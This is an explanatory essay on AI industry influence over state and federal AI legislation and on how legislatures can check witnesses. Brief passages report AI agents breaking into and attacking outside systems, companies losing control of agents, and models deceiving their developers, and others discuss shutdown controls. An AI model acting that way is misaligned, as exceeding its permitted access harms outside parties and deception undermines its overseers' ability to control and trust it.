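4. Look for other reasons for each change, such as a veto threat, campaign money, the cost to the state, public opinion, or a good argument that persuaded somebody.

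Dates can rule out some explanations. LegiScan's *Bill Texts* lists amended versions of SB 1047 from 5 June, 20 June, 3 July, 19 August and 22 August 2024. A letter Anthropic sent on 23 July can't explain anything in the first three versions, though an earlier phone call could.

When a bill's text matches a company's request, the company got what it wanted. Tran and colleagues cite the political scientist Daniel Carpenter's caution that this alone does not establish regulatory capture. Under Carpenter's 2013 test, a researcher needs a plausible account of what the public interest required, evidence that policy moved away from it and towards the industry's wishes, and evidence that the industry's efforts caused a good part of the move. Most accounts of lobbying include only the last two.

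Research on federal rules, which have a fuller record, gives mixed results. Some studies that Tran and colleagues review find that businesses have disproportionate influence on final rules, while analyses of very large sets of comments find at best weak links between what people ask for and what the rules contain. One study of 854 rules found that about two-thirds of agencies' citations to public comments came with no change to the binding text. Agencies may cite a comment mainly to protect the rule in court. A senator could likewise thank a witness whose testimony did not change the bill, so it is worth comparing the testimony with the bill's text.

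### SB 1047

Senator Scott Wiener, a San Francisco Democrat, introduced SB 1047 on 7 February 2024. According to DLA Piper's *California’s SB-1047* (2024), the bill would have required developers to make a safety determination before training an advanced model, meet various safety requirements and report incidents. A new Frontier Model Division would have overseen developers, and violations could have led to civil penalties. Foley's *California proposes the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems* explains that a "positive safety determination" meant a reasonable belief that the model did not have a hazardous capability or come close to having one.

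The bill's hazardous capabilities covered a few extreme threats: weapons that cause mass casualties, cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that do at least $500 million of damage, equally costly crimes by a model acting on its own, and other threats of similar severity. The bill applied only to models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, or models that performed as well as those.

SB 1047 already left out discrimination, privacy, lost jobs and dependence on chatbots before any company sent a letter about it. Wiener worked with AI safety groups and chose to write a bill about catastrophes. Altman and Amodei had warned the U.S. Senate about similar dangers the year before, but so had independent researchers such as Yoshua Bengio, who supported the bill. California's legislature was also considering separate bills on biased hiring tools and deepfakes, so SB 1047's narrow scope doesn't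 show that lawmakers were ignoring other harms.

Most of the large companies that took a position opposed the bill. In a letter quoted by the European Audiovisual Observatory, Meta's deputy chief privacy officer, Rob Sherman, wrote that it would "jeopardize open-source models relied on by startups and small businesses". Andreessen Horowitz (2024) told Wiener that the bill would hinder investment and weaken the country's global lead in technology. Executives and trade associations make the same arguments about competition and small business at hearings.

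Anthropic (2024) instead took a "support if amended" position in a letter to Buffy Wicks, who chaired the Assembly Appropriations Committee. Its main argument was that catastrophes were still hypothetical and nobody yet knew the best precautions, so the state should punish companies that caused a disaster rather than dictate safety measures beforehand.

The table follows the bill to the governor's desk and on to its successor, SB 53, which became law in 2025.

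| Duty or harm | SB 1047 as introduced | SB 1047 as sent to the governor | SB 53 as signed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mass-casualty weapons and major cyberattacks | Covered | Kept | Kept |
| Serious harm by a model acting on its own | Covered | Kept | Kept, and added reports of some cases where a model deceives its developer |
| Discrimination, privacy, jobs, dependence on chatbots | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |
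| Safety decision before training | Required | Replaced by a written safety plan and a duty of reasonable care | Companies must publish a safety plan and follow it |
| Ability to shut a model down | Required | Kept | Dropped |
| Annual independent audits | Not required | Added | Dropped |
| New state division for frontier models | Created | Dropped, with some powers moved to another agency | Dropped |
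| Reports of safety incidents | Required | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| Fines before any harm | Allowed | Limited mostly to actual harm or an imminent threat | Allowed for failing to publish or report |
| Checks on customers of large computing clusters | Required | Kept | Dropped |

The rows for harms hardly change. If narrowing means that a bill covers fewer failure modes, the company letters didn't narrow SB 1047. They helped reduce what developers had to do about the failure modes it already covered and limit when the state could step in.

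Anthropic got its two main requests in August 2024: the end of the Frontier Model Division and much less enforcement before harm. Campus Technology's *Anthropic Announces Cautious Support for New California AI Regulation Legislation* (2024) notes that some of the division's powers passed to the Government Operations Agency, which could set binding requirements for auditors. In a further letter, Anthropic (2024) listed requests it considered unmet, including dropping the checks on cloud customers, allowing more time to report incidents, and narrowing the protection for whistleblowers. It also objected that the attorney general could still ask a court to enforce the bill before any harm occurred, which it called "a vector for overreach".

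A year later, SB 53 met all three of those smaller requests. It has no customer checks, allows 15 days for most incident reports, and limits its main whistleblower protections to staff who work on the most serious risks. Comparing only the versions from the summer of 2024 would suggest that Anthropic lost on these points.

The evidence that Anthropic's letter mattered is unusually direct. Zeff (2024), in *California weakens bill to prevent AI disasters before final vote*, quotes Senator Wiener saying he had accepted "a number of very reasonable amendments" and addressed the core concerns of Anthropic and many others in the industry. But Wiener also had a reason to credit Anthropic, since support from a leading AI company made the bill look moderate.

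There were other pressures in the same weeks. The Appropriations Committee examines what bills cost the state, and a new division costs money. Governor Gavin Newsom had warned in May against over-regulating AI, so a veto was a real possibility. House Science Committee Democrats (2024) wrote to the Assembly's speaker on 19 August, four days after sending their "serious concerns" to Newsom, and said the amended bill still had substantial problems. Anthropic may also have persuaded people on the merits, because tests for dangerous capabilities were immature in 2024 and a legislator with no stake in the matter could reasonably have hesitated to write them into law.

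These explanations could all be true, and the last one is the hardest to fit into Carpenter's test. The amendments moved the bill towards what a company wanted, partly because of the company's letter. Whether they also moved it away from the public interest depends on how well a state division would have chosen precautions in 2025 and 2026, which nobody knows.

### The veto

The Assembly passed SB 1047 on 28 August with 48 votes in favour, according to FastDemocracy's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*. Newsom vetoed it a month later. He objected that it applied to the largest models whatever people used them for, while smaller models in risky settings might be just as dangerous. He also said the bill could give the public a "false sense of security".

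The argument in Newsom's veto message is close to the one IBM's Christina Montgomery made to the Senate in 2023 for use-based regulation, and the veto may be the clearest case of an industry framing deciding what happened to an AI bill. But governors can veto a bill for one reason and publicly give a more respectable one. Newsom also pointed out that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies.

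His later decisions offer some evidence of how much the argument influenced him. In October 2025 he vetoed a bill on employers' use of automated decisions because he thought it too broad, even though that use is risky by almost anyone's definition. The same month he signed a law on companion chatbots. So he sometimes accepted rules on particular uses, but he didn't treat them as a general replacement for the bill he had rejected.

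### SB 53

After the veto, Newsom asked a group of academics for advice. Their report, published in June 2025, recommended an approach that *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) describes in detail. Frontier companies hold much of the technical expertise, so the law lets them design their own safety practices but requires them to disclose the evidence. Government bodies then check the companies' claims. The aim is to gather evidence for later laws, since acting too early may entrench bad rules and waiting may leave people unprotected.

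In this way, the industry's information advantage became part of the law's design. A critic could call that a pure case of information capture. A supporter could answer that the law makes companies publish information they used to keep private, which is the opposite of letting them control it.

Who wrote the advice doesn't settle this question. Fei-Fei Li, one of the three academics who led the 2025 report, had co-founded an AI company and publicly opposed SB 1047. Another, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, helped to write *Trust but Verify* and has since moved to Anthropic. A third contributor to that later work has moved to the state emergency office, which receives the companies' incident reports. People with this expertise are scarce and move between jobs, so a job someone takes in 2026 is poor evidence of what they thought in 2025.

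Whether SB 53 became weaker or stronger depends on the starting point. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reports that the law lost safety and liability provisions after lobbying by the technology industry, and it clearly has fewer of them than SB 1047 did. In July 2025 SB 53 also included independent audits, which legislators removed before the final vote. But the bill grew from Wiener's first version, early that year, which contained little more than whistleblower protections and a plan for a public computing cluster. He added the duties to publish safety plans and report incidents only after the academics had reported.

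### New York's RAISE Act

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. The bill barred large developers from releasing a frontier model that created an unreasonable risk of a disaster that would kill or seriously injure at least 100 people or do $1 billion of damage. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December after legislators agreed to amend it.

| | As passed in June 2025 | As signed, with the agreed amendments |
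|---|---|---|
| Release of a model with an unreasonable risk of disaster | Banned | Ban dropped |
| Who has to comply | Developers that had spent over $100 million on computing for frontier models | Frontier developers with over $500 million in annual revenue |
| Maximum fine | $10 million, then $30 million for repeat violations | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Kept |
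| Oversight office | None | Added, in the Department of Financial Services |

As in California, the final bill kept the harms but dropped the strongest duty. The result looks much like SB 53, and Ziosi counts New York and Illinois as states that followed California's model. Hochul presented the similarity as an advantage because two large states would have a common standard. Companies had been asking for such uniformity, but a governor could want it without hearing from them.

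Two other pressures arose between the vote and the signature. In November a political committee backed by Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's Greg Brockman announced that it would spend money to oppose the congressional campaign of Alex Bores, one of the act's two main authors. This came too late to affect the June text but might have worried other politicians. President Trump issued his order against obstructive state AI laws about a week before Hochul signed.

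### Colorado's law on discrimination

Unlike SB 1047, Colorado's SB 24-205 addressed discrimination by AI systems. The 2024 law required developers and users of high-risk systems to take reasonable care to protect people from it in decisions such as hiring and lending. Users also had to carry out impact assessments and tell people about the system.

Colorado Governor Jared Polis signed the state's AI law with reservations and urged legislators to revise it before it was due to take effect in February 2026. In August 2025 they postponed it to the end of June 2026. In May 2026 both chambers passed SB 189, a bill to repeal the law and replace it with rules based on disclosure. *The Framework Newsletter 05.12.2026* (2026) reported that the bill would eliminate the law's core accountability requirements, including the impact assessments.

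People rejected by biased software would be more likely to learn that software was involved, but the company would no longer have to look for the bias in advance. This suits both the businesses that sell AI tools and those that buy them, and both groups had complained about the original law. But Polis had doubts about that law from the day he signed it, and Trump's order singled it out by name. Senator Robert Rodriguez sponsored both the original and the replacement. He may have changed his mind, or decided that a weaker law was better than one that never took effect.

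### Bias and disclosure in Idaho and Illinois

The retreat from preventing bias to disclosing the use of AI began before the current lobbying boom. Jacobson and colleagues describe two earlier laws that changed in the same way, and neither change can be explained simply by the influence of AI companies.

In 2019 Idaho legislators considered a bill on the software that courts use to estimate whether a defendant is safe to release before trial. Its sponsor, the Republican Greg Chaney, originally wanted proof that these tools were free of bias. Jeff Clayton, who ran a trade association of bail insurers, helped to draft and amend the bill. The association's members make money from defendants who need bail, so they would lose business if the software led judges to release more people without bail.

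Clayton was therefore an expert with a commercial interest who wanted regulation. He told the committee that transparency was "the heart and most important piece" of the bill, whether or not anyone could solve racial bias. A legislator denied that the software was biased. A representative of defence lawyers called the concern speculative and said the real injustice was the bail system. Legislators removed the bias requirement and kept public access to the tools' documents and data, with no exemption for trade secrets. The bill then passed unanimously.

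The final text matched what Clayton had said mattered most. But it also met his opponents' objections, and people doubted that anyone could validate a tool as "free of bias." Someone who read only Clayton's testimony and the final law would probably give him too much credit for the deletion.

In Illinois, also in 2019, legislators passed a law requiring employers to tell applicants when AI would analyse their video interviews, and to get their consent. The law did not address bias. Industry witnesses can't have persuaded the House committee to leave bias out, because the committee heard no witnesses and held no debate. Two years later, an amendment required some employers to collect and report the race and ethnicity of applicants and hires. A small group of Republicans voted against it, even though it required nothing more.

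Jacobson and colleagues explain both laws largely by party politics, since Democrats and Republicans can both support disclosure. In their survey of state legislators, 67% of Democrats preferred formal government regulation of AI, while 53% of Republicans preferred less formal oversight and another 8% wanted the industry to regulate itself. Yet 45% of all legislators supported making companies assess the risks of some AI products, with no reliable difference between the parties. A Democrat who expects to lose on a strong bill may accept a disclosure rule as a first step, and a Republican may accept it because it implicitly approves the use of the technology.

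So a bill can lose its strongest duties as it gathers votes, even without lobbying. Mary Flowers, an Illinois Democrat, worried that notification alone would give employers cover to use the software. People have much the same worry about disclosure rules that companies propose, and it applies whoever wrote the rule.

### When industry loses

Testimony and lobbying were not enough to enact a moratorium on state AI laws. Many technology companies and their associations wanted one, and the House passed a ten-year version, but the Senate rejected the moratorium by 99 votes to 1 in July 2025.

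The moratorium was less unpopular than the margin suggests. Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, had agreed to a five-year compromise with Ted Cruz, then withdrew because she thought it did too little to protect children and performers. Once the deal collapsed, even Cruz voted to remove the moratorium. Tennessee has a large music industry and a law against imitating singers' voices with AI, so the technology companies lost partly to another industry. Child safety groups had also objected, as had state attorneys general and governors from both parties.

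Colorado's laws on insurance pricing and facial recognition also passed over industry's objections. The facial recognition law paused new purchases by police and schools. The insurance law was less of a defeat for industry than it appears, because it left companies to test their own systems and report the results, with no enforcement. In California, SB 1047 passed both houses despite opposition from most of the large technology companies, but the governor vetoed it. Companies that lose a vote can still do well if a governor is sympathetic or a later session reopens the law.

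### California asks the companies for help

By the autumn of 2026, AI agents had broken into outside systems, and California legislators wanted to know whether SB 53 was working. On 27 October, an Assembly committee chaired by Rebecca Bauer-Kahan questioned company executives and other experts about cases of companies losing control of their agents. Leathley (2026), in *California lawmakers call for 'comprehensive' slate of AI safeguards and regulations*, reports that Bauer-Kahan promised a package of bills "comprehensive in its protection of our communities". Lawmakers also called on AI companies to help write the new rules.

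The invitation came while the committee was criticising the companies, which shows how much legislators can depend on people they distrust. The invitation also gave the companies a chance to supply draft text before a bill existed.

Anthropic had already sent its advice to Newsom, who had signed an order in September setting up a group to recommend stronger safety rules. In a letter dated 15 October, it argued that independent evaluators should report risks to the attorney general, who could ask a court to pause a model if it posed a near-term risk of catastrophic harm. The court could bar the company from releasing the model, using it internally or developing it further. Anthropic also wanted public risk reports at least every six months and outside auditors working inside the leading companies, paid from a state-run fund that the companies would pay into. Stanciuc (2026) reports these details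 in *Anthropic tells Governor Gavin Newsom courts should be able to block risky*.

In 2024 Anthropic complained that SB 1047 would let the attorney general go to court before any harm had occurred. In 2026 it proposed a version of that power. The new proposal is narrower, because it requires a review and a serious risk, while SB 1047 would have let the attorney general enforce every part of the bill this way. Anthropic's reversal was therefore only partial, but it had dropped its general preference for punishing disasters afterwards. Amodei says he changed his mind in a similar way because the technology became more dangerous, and the events of 2026 make that believable. They also suggest that the clause Anthropic criticised in 2024 would have been worth having.

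Anthropic had interests in the outcome. *Newsom bets California government on Anthropic AI* (Chakraborty, 2026) describes its partnership with the state government as part of Newsom's plan to make California a testing ground for AI in government. Anthropic had also faced the June export controls on its models, which the Commerce Department later lifted, according to *Anthropic tells California governor courts should be able to block risky AI* (Rozen, 2026). A company with that experience might well prefer a judge to an official who can act alone, and that preference could be self-interested and still produce a better law.

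In the letter, Anthropic also tried to steer legislators away from a law focused on "kill switches". It agreed that leading developers should be able to shut their models down quickly, but warned that such a law could give officials a "false sense of reassurance". It preferred targeted steps, such as disabling one agent or cutting off one customer. In a letter five days later, OpenAI backed shutdown controls and auditors inside companies but not court orders to block models.

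On 7 December Bauer-Kahan introduced AB 1, which makes it possible to compare these requests with a text. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act* (2026) summarises the bill:

- State-assigned evaluators would work inside the largest frontier developers.
- Developers would have to assess catastrophic risk before using a model internally or releasing it.
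- They would report incidents within 24 hours, or within one hour if lives were at imminent risk.
- The state emergency office could issue emergency orders to contain an incident.

The bill's provision for evaluators inside the labs matches what both companies had asked for. The emergency orders differ from Anthropic's plan because an agency would issue them without first having to persuade a court. The one-hour deadline conflicts with Anthropic's 2024 complaint that reporting periods were too short. Two advocacy groups, Encode AI and the Secure AI Project, co-sponsored the bill and may have wanted embedded evaluators as much as the companies did, so the match on evaluators doesn't show who taught whom.

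AB 1 also closes a gap in SB 53. Under the 2025 law, companies generally must report a loss of control only if it causes death or injury. According to Bauer-Kahan's summary, it is unclear whether any of the past year's incidents met that threshold, and much of what the public knows comes from the companies' voluntary reports.

### The risks that official texts cover least

Individual bills can't show whether lawmaking as a whole neglects particular failure modes. *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to showing this. It covers 684 documents that came from US federal bodies and were last active between January 2020 and 20 January 2026. They are from a collection maintained by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), which MIT's researchers had rated with a language model. In the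 table, "detailed measures" means that a document sets out specific steps against the risk, usually in a paragraph or more.

| Risk | Documents that mention it | Share of the 684 | Documents with detailed measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security flaws in AI systems | 332 | 49% | 73 |
| Loss of privacy | 184 | 27% | 48 |
| Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm | 112 | 16% | 48 |
| Unfair discrimination | 87 | 13% | 37 |
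| AI pursuing its own goals against human ones | 38 | 6% | 10 |
| Environmental harm | 38 | 6% | 2 |
| Inequality and worse jobs | 36 | 5% | 7 |
| Concentration of power | 21 | 3% | 1 |
| Loss of value of human work and culture | 16 | 2% | 0 |
| Several AI systems interacting | 9 | 1% | 1 |
| AI welfare | 0 | 0% | 0 |

The documents include proposals as well as enacted laws, so the figures measure official attention more than law in force. The collection also leaves out general laws that can apply to AI without mentioning it, such as decades-old bans on discrimination in hiring. The researchers checked the language models against human reviewers on only six documents before using them to rate the whole collection. Still, a smaller study had a similar result. *Most AI Governance Doesn't Govern* (Franklin, 2026) scored 21 AI laws, standards and similar instruments from 0 to 3 on 29 risks. The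 average was 0.64, and economic and societal risks were almost entirely unaddressed.

Some of the rows with little coverage are what we would expect if companies steered lawmakers away from awkward subjects. Few AI companies would volunteer that they might concentrate power, worsen jobs or use too much electricity. But interacting AI systems and AI welfare also get little coverage, and companies have no obvious reason to hide those in particular. Hung and colleagues suggest that attention goes to risks that fit existing legal categories, such as security and privacy, and that the neglected risks are technically difficult, politically divisive or hard to blame on anyone.

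The loss-of-control row fits the narrowing theory worst. Altman, Amodei and others had been warning Congress about extreme risks since 2023, but by January 2026 only ten federal documents had dealt in any detail with AI pursuing its own goals. If company testimony strongly shaped federal texts, we would expect more such documents. Perhaps the warnings were too vague to draft from, or other company witnesses offset them by talking about China.

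The count also ends months before a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked outside systems. Running the same analysis on documents from the second half of 2026 would show whether that summer's events added more about loss of control to official texts than three years of testimony had.

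## How can a legislature check what it is told?

A committee can be poorly informed about AI because it doesn't know who is paying a witness, because the chair invited only one side, because its staff can't test a technical claim, or because only the company has the facts. Most of the remedies already exist somewhere. Disclosure takes the least effort, but it helps only with hidden interests.

### Who is paying the witness?

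Witnesses from outside government who testify to the US House disclose their government money, and their roles in organisations with an interest in the hearing's subject, on a "Truth in Testimony" form. The form varies by committee. The Energy and Commerce Committee's version has only a yes-or-no box for such roles, as in *Witness Disclosure Requirement* (Ramzanali, 2025), completed for a June 2025 hearing on AI. The Financial Services Committee makes witnesses name the organisation. Before a September 2025 hearing on AI in finance, Gorfine (2025) named an advisory board of cloud service providers in *Truth in Testimony Disclosure Form*.

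Neither version has a question about money from private companies. Both men also testified as individuals, which the rules allow, and nothing suggests that either was hiding anything. But only a witness who represents an organisation must also list that organisation's government money.

Responsible Statecraft's *How corporate, foreign influence creeps into Congress*, based on research centred on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, reports that 90 of 137 think-tank witnesses since 2021 testified in a personal capacity. Witnesses also decide for themselves which grants relate to the hearing. POGO's *Foreign Influence at the Witness Table?* examined forms from Atlantic Council witnesses and found that none listed a federal grant, although the think tank's annual report named six US government offices as major donors.

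Committees can learn more about witnesses' funding by asking about specific sources. The House Armed Services Committee asks about money from defence contractors, and a Hudson Institute fellow who testified there about drones disclosed funding from Northrop Grumman, Lockheed Martin and General Atomics. The Foreign Affairs Committee didn't ask, and none of the think tanks that testified to it from 2021 to 2024 disclosed the money they had received from large Pentagon contractors, which totalled at least $20 million. A committee writing an AI bill could ask about payments from AI developers, chipmakers and foundations that campaign on AI.

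| Where | What a witness must reveal | What can stay hidden |
|---|---|---|
| US House | Related federal and foreign-government money, and roles in interested organisations | Company funding, shares, and an employer's grants if the witness appears as an individual |
| US Senate | No general requirement | Any interest the witness doesn't volunteer |
| Florida Senate | Which client a lobbyist represents, or who paid for a non-lobbyist's travel, meals or lodging | Research funding and shares |
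| Texas House | Whom the witness represents and whether they support the bill | Who funds that person or group |

The Florida row comes from the Florida Senate's *Appearance Record* (2021), a form that speakers hand in at the meeting. The Texas row comes from a witness list published by the Texas House (2025). The state forms are simpler than the federal one, but they cover members of the public who sign up to speak as well as invited experts. They work well for lobbyists but less well for academics, whose interests are harder to see.

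Several attempts to widen the federal rules have failed. Senator Chuck Grassley's *Witness Sunshine Resolution* (2010) would have made U.S. Senate witnesses report relationships and substantial financial interests. In 2021 Representative Jim Banks tried to make House witnesses list their employers' foreign-government donors even when the witnesses testified as individuals. Axios' *First look* (2021) described the change as a dramatic expansion of the rules. Banks' proposal had 40 co-sponsors, including Mike Johnson, now the speaker, but never got past the Rules Committee.

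It is also unclear how much disclosure would help members. In a 2005 experiment by Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore, people estimated the value of coins in a jar with help from advisers who had seen it up close. Some advisers earned more if the estimate was too high. When they had to disclose this, they exaggerated more, and the people they advised did not discount the advice enough to make up for it. The result may not apply to a Senate hearing, where a rival witness or a journalist can use the disclosure. But House forms may appear online as late as the day after the hearing, too late for members to ask about them there.

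### Experts on the legislature's own staff

Members who know a witness's interests still have to judge whether the witness is right. In an experiment by Camp and colleagues, a legislative staffer influenced legislators, but an outside advocate with the same information did not. This is the best evidence for employing people who can help members judge what witnesses tell them. Congress employed such people in its Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) until it closed the office in 1995.

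The nearest replacement is a science and technology team at the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress. The GAO set up the team in 2019 to write reports that explain a technology and set out policy options. A 2025 report covered the environmental effects of generative AI, a subject that federal documents on AI mostly neglect. The team found that developers generally weren't reporting how much energy and water their models used. In-house experts can therefore notice what executives leave out, but they may not be able to find the missing information without the company's data.

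We don't know how much the team changes legislation. The GAO often measures its success by how many of its recommendations agencies carry out, but technology assessments mostly offer options, so that measure doesn't apply to them.

The UK's Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology (POST), founded in 1989, is smaller and works faster. It is best known for four-page briefings, including some on AI. The writers, many of them doctoral students on short placements, interview people in companies, universities, government and campaign groups, then send the draft to outside reviewers. The briefings also help with one-sided panels, because committee chairs don't choose whom the writers consult. An MP who reads one before a session would at least know which harms the witnesses had skipped. But POST works on many subjects besides AI, and few of its staff could examine a frontier model.

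American states have mostly relied on fellows. Since 2009, a California programme has placed scientists and engineers in the legislature for a year each to analyse bills and brief members. Fellows at a Missouri nonprofit write short summaries of research relevant to legislation. Such programmes are most useful where staff are scarce, but states that pay legislators almost nothing are also unlikely to pay for scientists. The programmes' main weakness is turnover, since a fellow who spends the autumn learning how AI companies test their models may leave before the next AI bill.

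Reviving the OTA would not require a new law, because Congress cut off its money without repealing the statute that created it. In 2019 the House voted to give it $6 million, but the Senate didn't agree. A review that Congress had commissioned from the National Academy of Public Administration then recommended strengthening the GAO and the Congressional Research Service instead. Supporters of a separate office want a body that legislators direct and that only assesses technology. The GAO has the advantage of already existing, and as an auditor it has a right to obtain records from federal agencies, though that right doesn't extend to AI companies' internal tests.

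### Fellows with outside funders

Outside funders also pay for some of Congress's technical staff, including the AI fellows whom technology companies help to fund. Other staff come through TechCongress, which places technologists in congressional offices, and the Horizon Institute for Public Service, whose main funder has been Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving.

In October 2023 Politico reported on Horizon's fellows in Congress and federal agencies. Critics argued that a foundation worried about AI causing a catastrophe was paying for the people who would advise on AI law, and that this would draw attention away from bias, privacy and the power of the largest companies. The foundation's links to Anthropic strengthened the objection, because licensing requirements for advanced models might also benefit the firms that already build them.

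Horizon replied that it doesn't take policy positions or tell fellows what to recommend, and that its funders don't choose the fellows or where they work. The offices select and supervise the fellows, as they do with older fellowships, and can ignore advice they dislike.

This answers the charge that the donor gives orders, but it doesn't fully answer the subtler worry that free help changes what an office works on. A foundation that pays for experts on biological weapons and loss of control will tend to leave offices better prepared on those subjects, however independent each fellow is. The same applies to Microsoft or Google, and Congress should not treat their donations more favorably.

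There is little sign that people concerned with extreme risk have captured federal policy, since few federal AI documents discuss loss of control in any detail. There might have been even fewer without the fellows, but that would hardly amount to capture. California's SB 1047 is a better example for the critics, since its author worked with AI safety groups and the bill covered only catastrophes.

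Congress could reduce the problem by paying fellows itself, or by publishing each fellow's funder and the bills they work on. UK parliamentary committees offer a partial model. They can appoint specialist advisers, usually academics, for a particular inquiry, and they pay these advisers and publish their declared interests. Advisers help choose witnesses and draft questions, which gives them more influence over a hearing than most witnesses have.

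### What a subpoena can get

Disclosure and in-house experts do little when a company has the facts and won't share them. According to the Congressional Research Service, most people accept an invitation to testify before a Senate committee as a chance to publicise their views, and committees can subpoena those who decline. House committees also have this power and can delegate it to the chair (Congressional Research Service, *House Rules Changes Affecting Committee Procedure in the 119th Congress (2025-2026)*, 2025). The minority party usually can't issue a subpoena if the majority objects, so subpoenas do little about a panel the majority has stacked.

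The best recent test is the New York City Council's use of subpoenas. In January, *New York City Council Poised to Reinvigorate Investigative Authorities and Issue Subpoenas* (Inside Political Law, 2026) reported that Julie Menin, the Council's new speaker, intended to subpoena private parties for the first time. By August she had issued no subpoenas (City & State, *Where are the subpoenas Julie Menin touted?*, 2026). In late September she issued her first as speaker, to Elon Musk's SpaceXAI (Tissera, *The City Council has subpoenaed Elon Musk’s SpaceXAI*, 2026). Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta had agreed to appear under oath without a subpoena (Stan, *'These firms owe it to the public': NYC Council subpoenas SpaceXAI*, 2026).

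SpaceXAI still missed the hearing on 5 October. After the Council threatened further legal action, the company sent Gabriela Castillo Madrid, its senior manager of global government affairs, to a second hearing on 16 October. The most specific evidence that day came from Devin Kim, who alleges that the company fired him for raising safety concerns about its chatbot, Grok. He said that only three of its 200 technical employees had worked on safety training while he was there. Castillo Madrid testified that she hadn't known about his dismissal or his allegations, according to BKReader's *NYC Council Holds Follow-Up AI Safety Hearing on SpaceXAI*.

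She may well have been telling the truth, which is the problem with letting the company pick the witness. The Council got a witness under oath but learned little from her. Demanding staffing records would have been a better way to check Kim's figure. The Riverdale Press' *‘Unable to produce answers to basic questions,’ De La Rosa on SpaceXAI* (2026) reported that Carmen De La Rosa, who chairs the technology committee, said AI companies had been "unable to produce answers to basic questions" on subjects such as privacy and rogue AI. She planned to send follow-up letters.

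Menin also tried a check that needed no cooperation from the company. She told the hearing that Grok had made a sexualised image of her within seconds, and asked how that fitted with its strict controls. Any legislator can test a public chatbot this way, but such a test won't reveal weak security inside a company or how a hiring tool treats thousands of applicants.

Prosecutors have stronger powers and more staff than legislatures. In June 2026, 42 state attorneys general joined in a subpoena to OpenAI (Harvey, 2026, *42 States Subpoena OpenAI, Days After Its Trillion-Dollar IPO Filing*). But attorneys general look for violations of existing law and may keep the evidence confidential for years, so legislators can't count on seeing it when they decide what the next law should cover.

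### Whistleblowers and incident reports

Employees can tell a committee things that nobody would think to subpoena. Until 2024 OpenAI pressed departing staff to sign agreements not to criticise the company, and those who refused risked losing equity they had already earned. The company dropped the practice after the press reported it. Ordinary whistleblower law would have been little help to many of these employees. As former employees argued in an open letter in June 2024, it mostly protects people who report illegal conduct, and much of what worried them wasn't illegal.

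Grassley's AI Whistleblower Protection Act, introduced in 2025, would protect people who report a substantial danger to public safety even if the company has broken no law. This protection matters most before a legislature has acted, when it has the most to learn. California's SB 53 protects a narrower group of staff who report catastrophic risks.

The New York City Council is also considering a bill that would give whistleblowers part of any fine the city recovers from an AI company. The Securities and Exchange Commission already does this for financial fraud, and the payments have brought in many tips. But the reward depends on a fine, so it wouldn't pay anyone for reporting a harm the law doesn't yet cover. Chen reported that Menin had also invited current and former employees to come forward confidentially, which costs the city almost nothing.

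Whistleblowers' claims need checking too. Whistleblowers may have a grievance, and they know their own part of the company best. Kim's figure of three in 200 could be exact, or it could leave out people who did safety work under another title.

A legal duty to report incidents doesn't depend on anyone risking their job. SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act impose one on the largest developers, and another of the New York City bills would make city contractors report AI safety incidents within 24 hours. Such a duty can also make it an offence to leave something out, whereas an executive who omits the worst detail from an opening statement to a committee usually faces no consequences. In October 2023 a driverless Cruise car in San Francisco hit a pedestrian whom another car had already struck, and dragged her about 20 feet. Cruise left the dragging out of its reports to the federal road safety regulator.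 Because the regulator required crash reports, Cruise had to pay a $1.5 million penalty, and it later admitted to filing a false report.

Legislators may not see the reports, though. Under SB 53, companies file them with California's emergency office, which keeps them out of public records requests. From 2027, the office must send the legislature an anonymised summary each year. Members will learn how many incidents happened and roughly what kind, but probably not enough to question a particular company.

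Reporting duties can also narrow what legislators learn. SB 53 and the RAISE Act define incidents around catastrophic harm, so their reports will probably give the state regular information about dangerous models but none about chatbots that encourage dependence or software that rejects older applicants. In a few years, legislators may know much more about loss of control than about discrimination because they required companies to report only the first.

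### What the remedies cost

These checks take time, and a committee with a few hours for a hearing may spend much of that time on who funds whom. Stricter rules would also put off some witnesses more than others. OpenAI has lawyers to fill in forms and prepare staff to testify under oath, while a start-up founder or a junior academic might decline the invitation. Companies that do testify may give more cautious answers, as the four in New York may have done under oath.

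Rules that apply only to hearings may also move more of the teaching into private settings. Dickinson describes a similar shift in federal agencies, where rulemaking has become so slow and legally risky that officials increasingly rely on informal guidance, which is less open to the public. A company that found testifying too troublesome could still hold a closed briefing or host a dinner, neither of which is covered by a witness form.

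Expert bodies are also slow, and one complaint against the OTA was that its reports arrived too late to be useful. Their funding is easy to cut, too. In 2025 the House Appropriations Committee approved a bill that would have cut the GAO's budget by about half. Congress eventually kept the budget roughly level, but an office that depends on annual funding has a reason to avoid annoying the majority.

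Industry capture of a parliamentary office is harder to spot than the office's abolition. The people best able to assess frontier models have often worked for the companies that build them, and they can earn far more by going back. A House of Lords committee that studied large language models in 2024 raised this concern about government and called for safeguards against "inadvertent regulatory capture" and groupthink. A parliamentary office would face the same problem, but could limit it by publishing staff interests and sending drafts to reviewers who disagree with each other. That would make its reports even slower, and a committee about to vote might go back to asking the companies.
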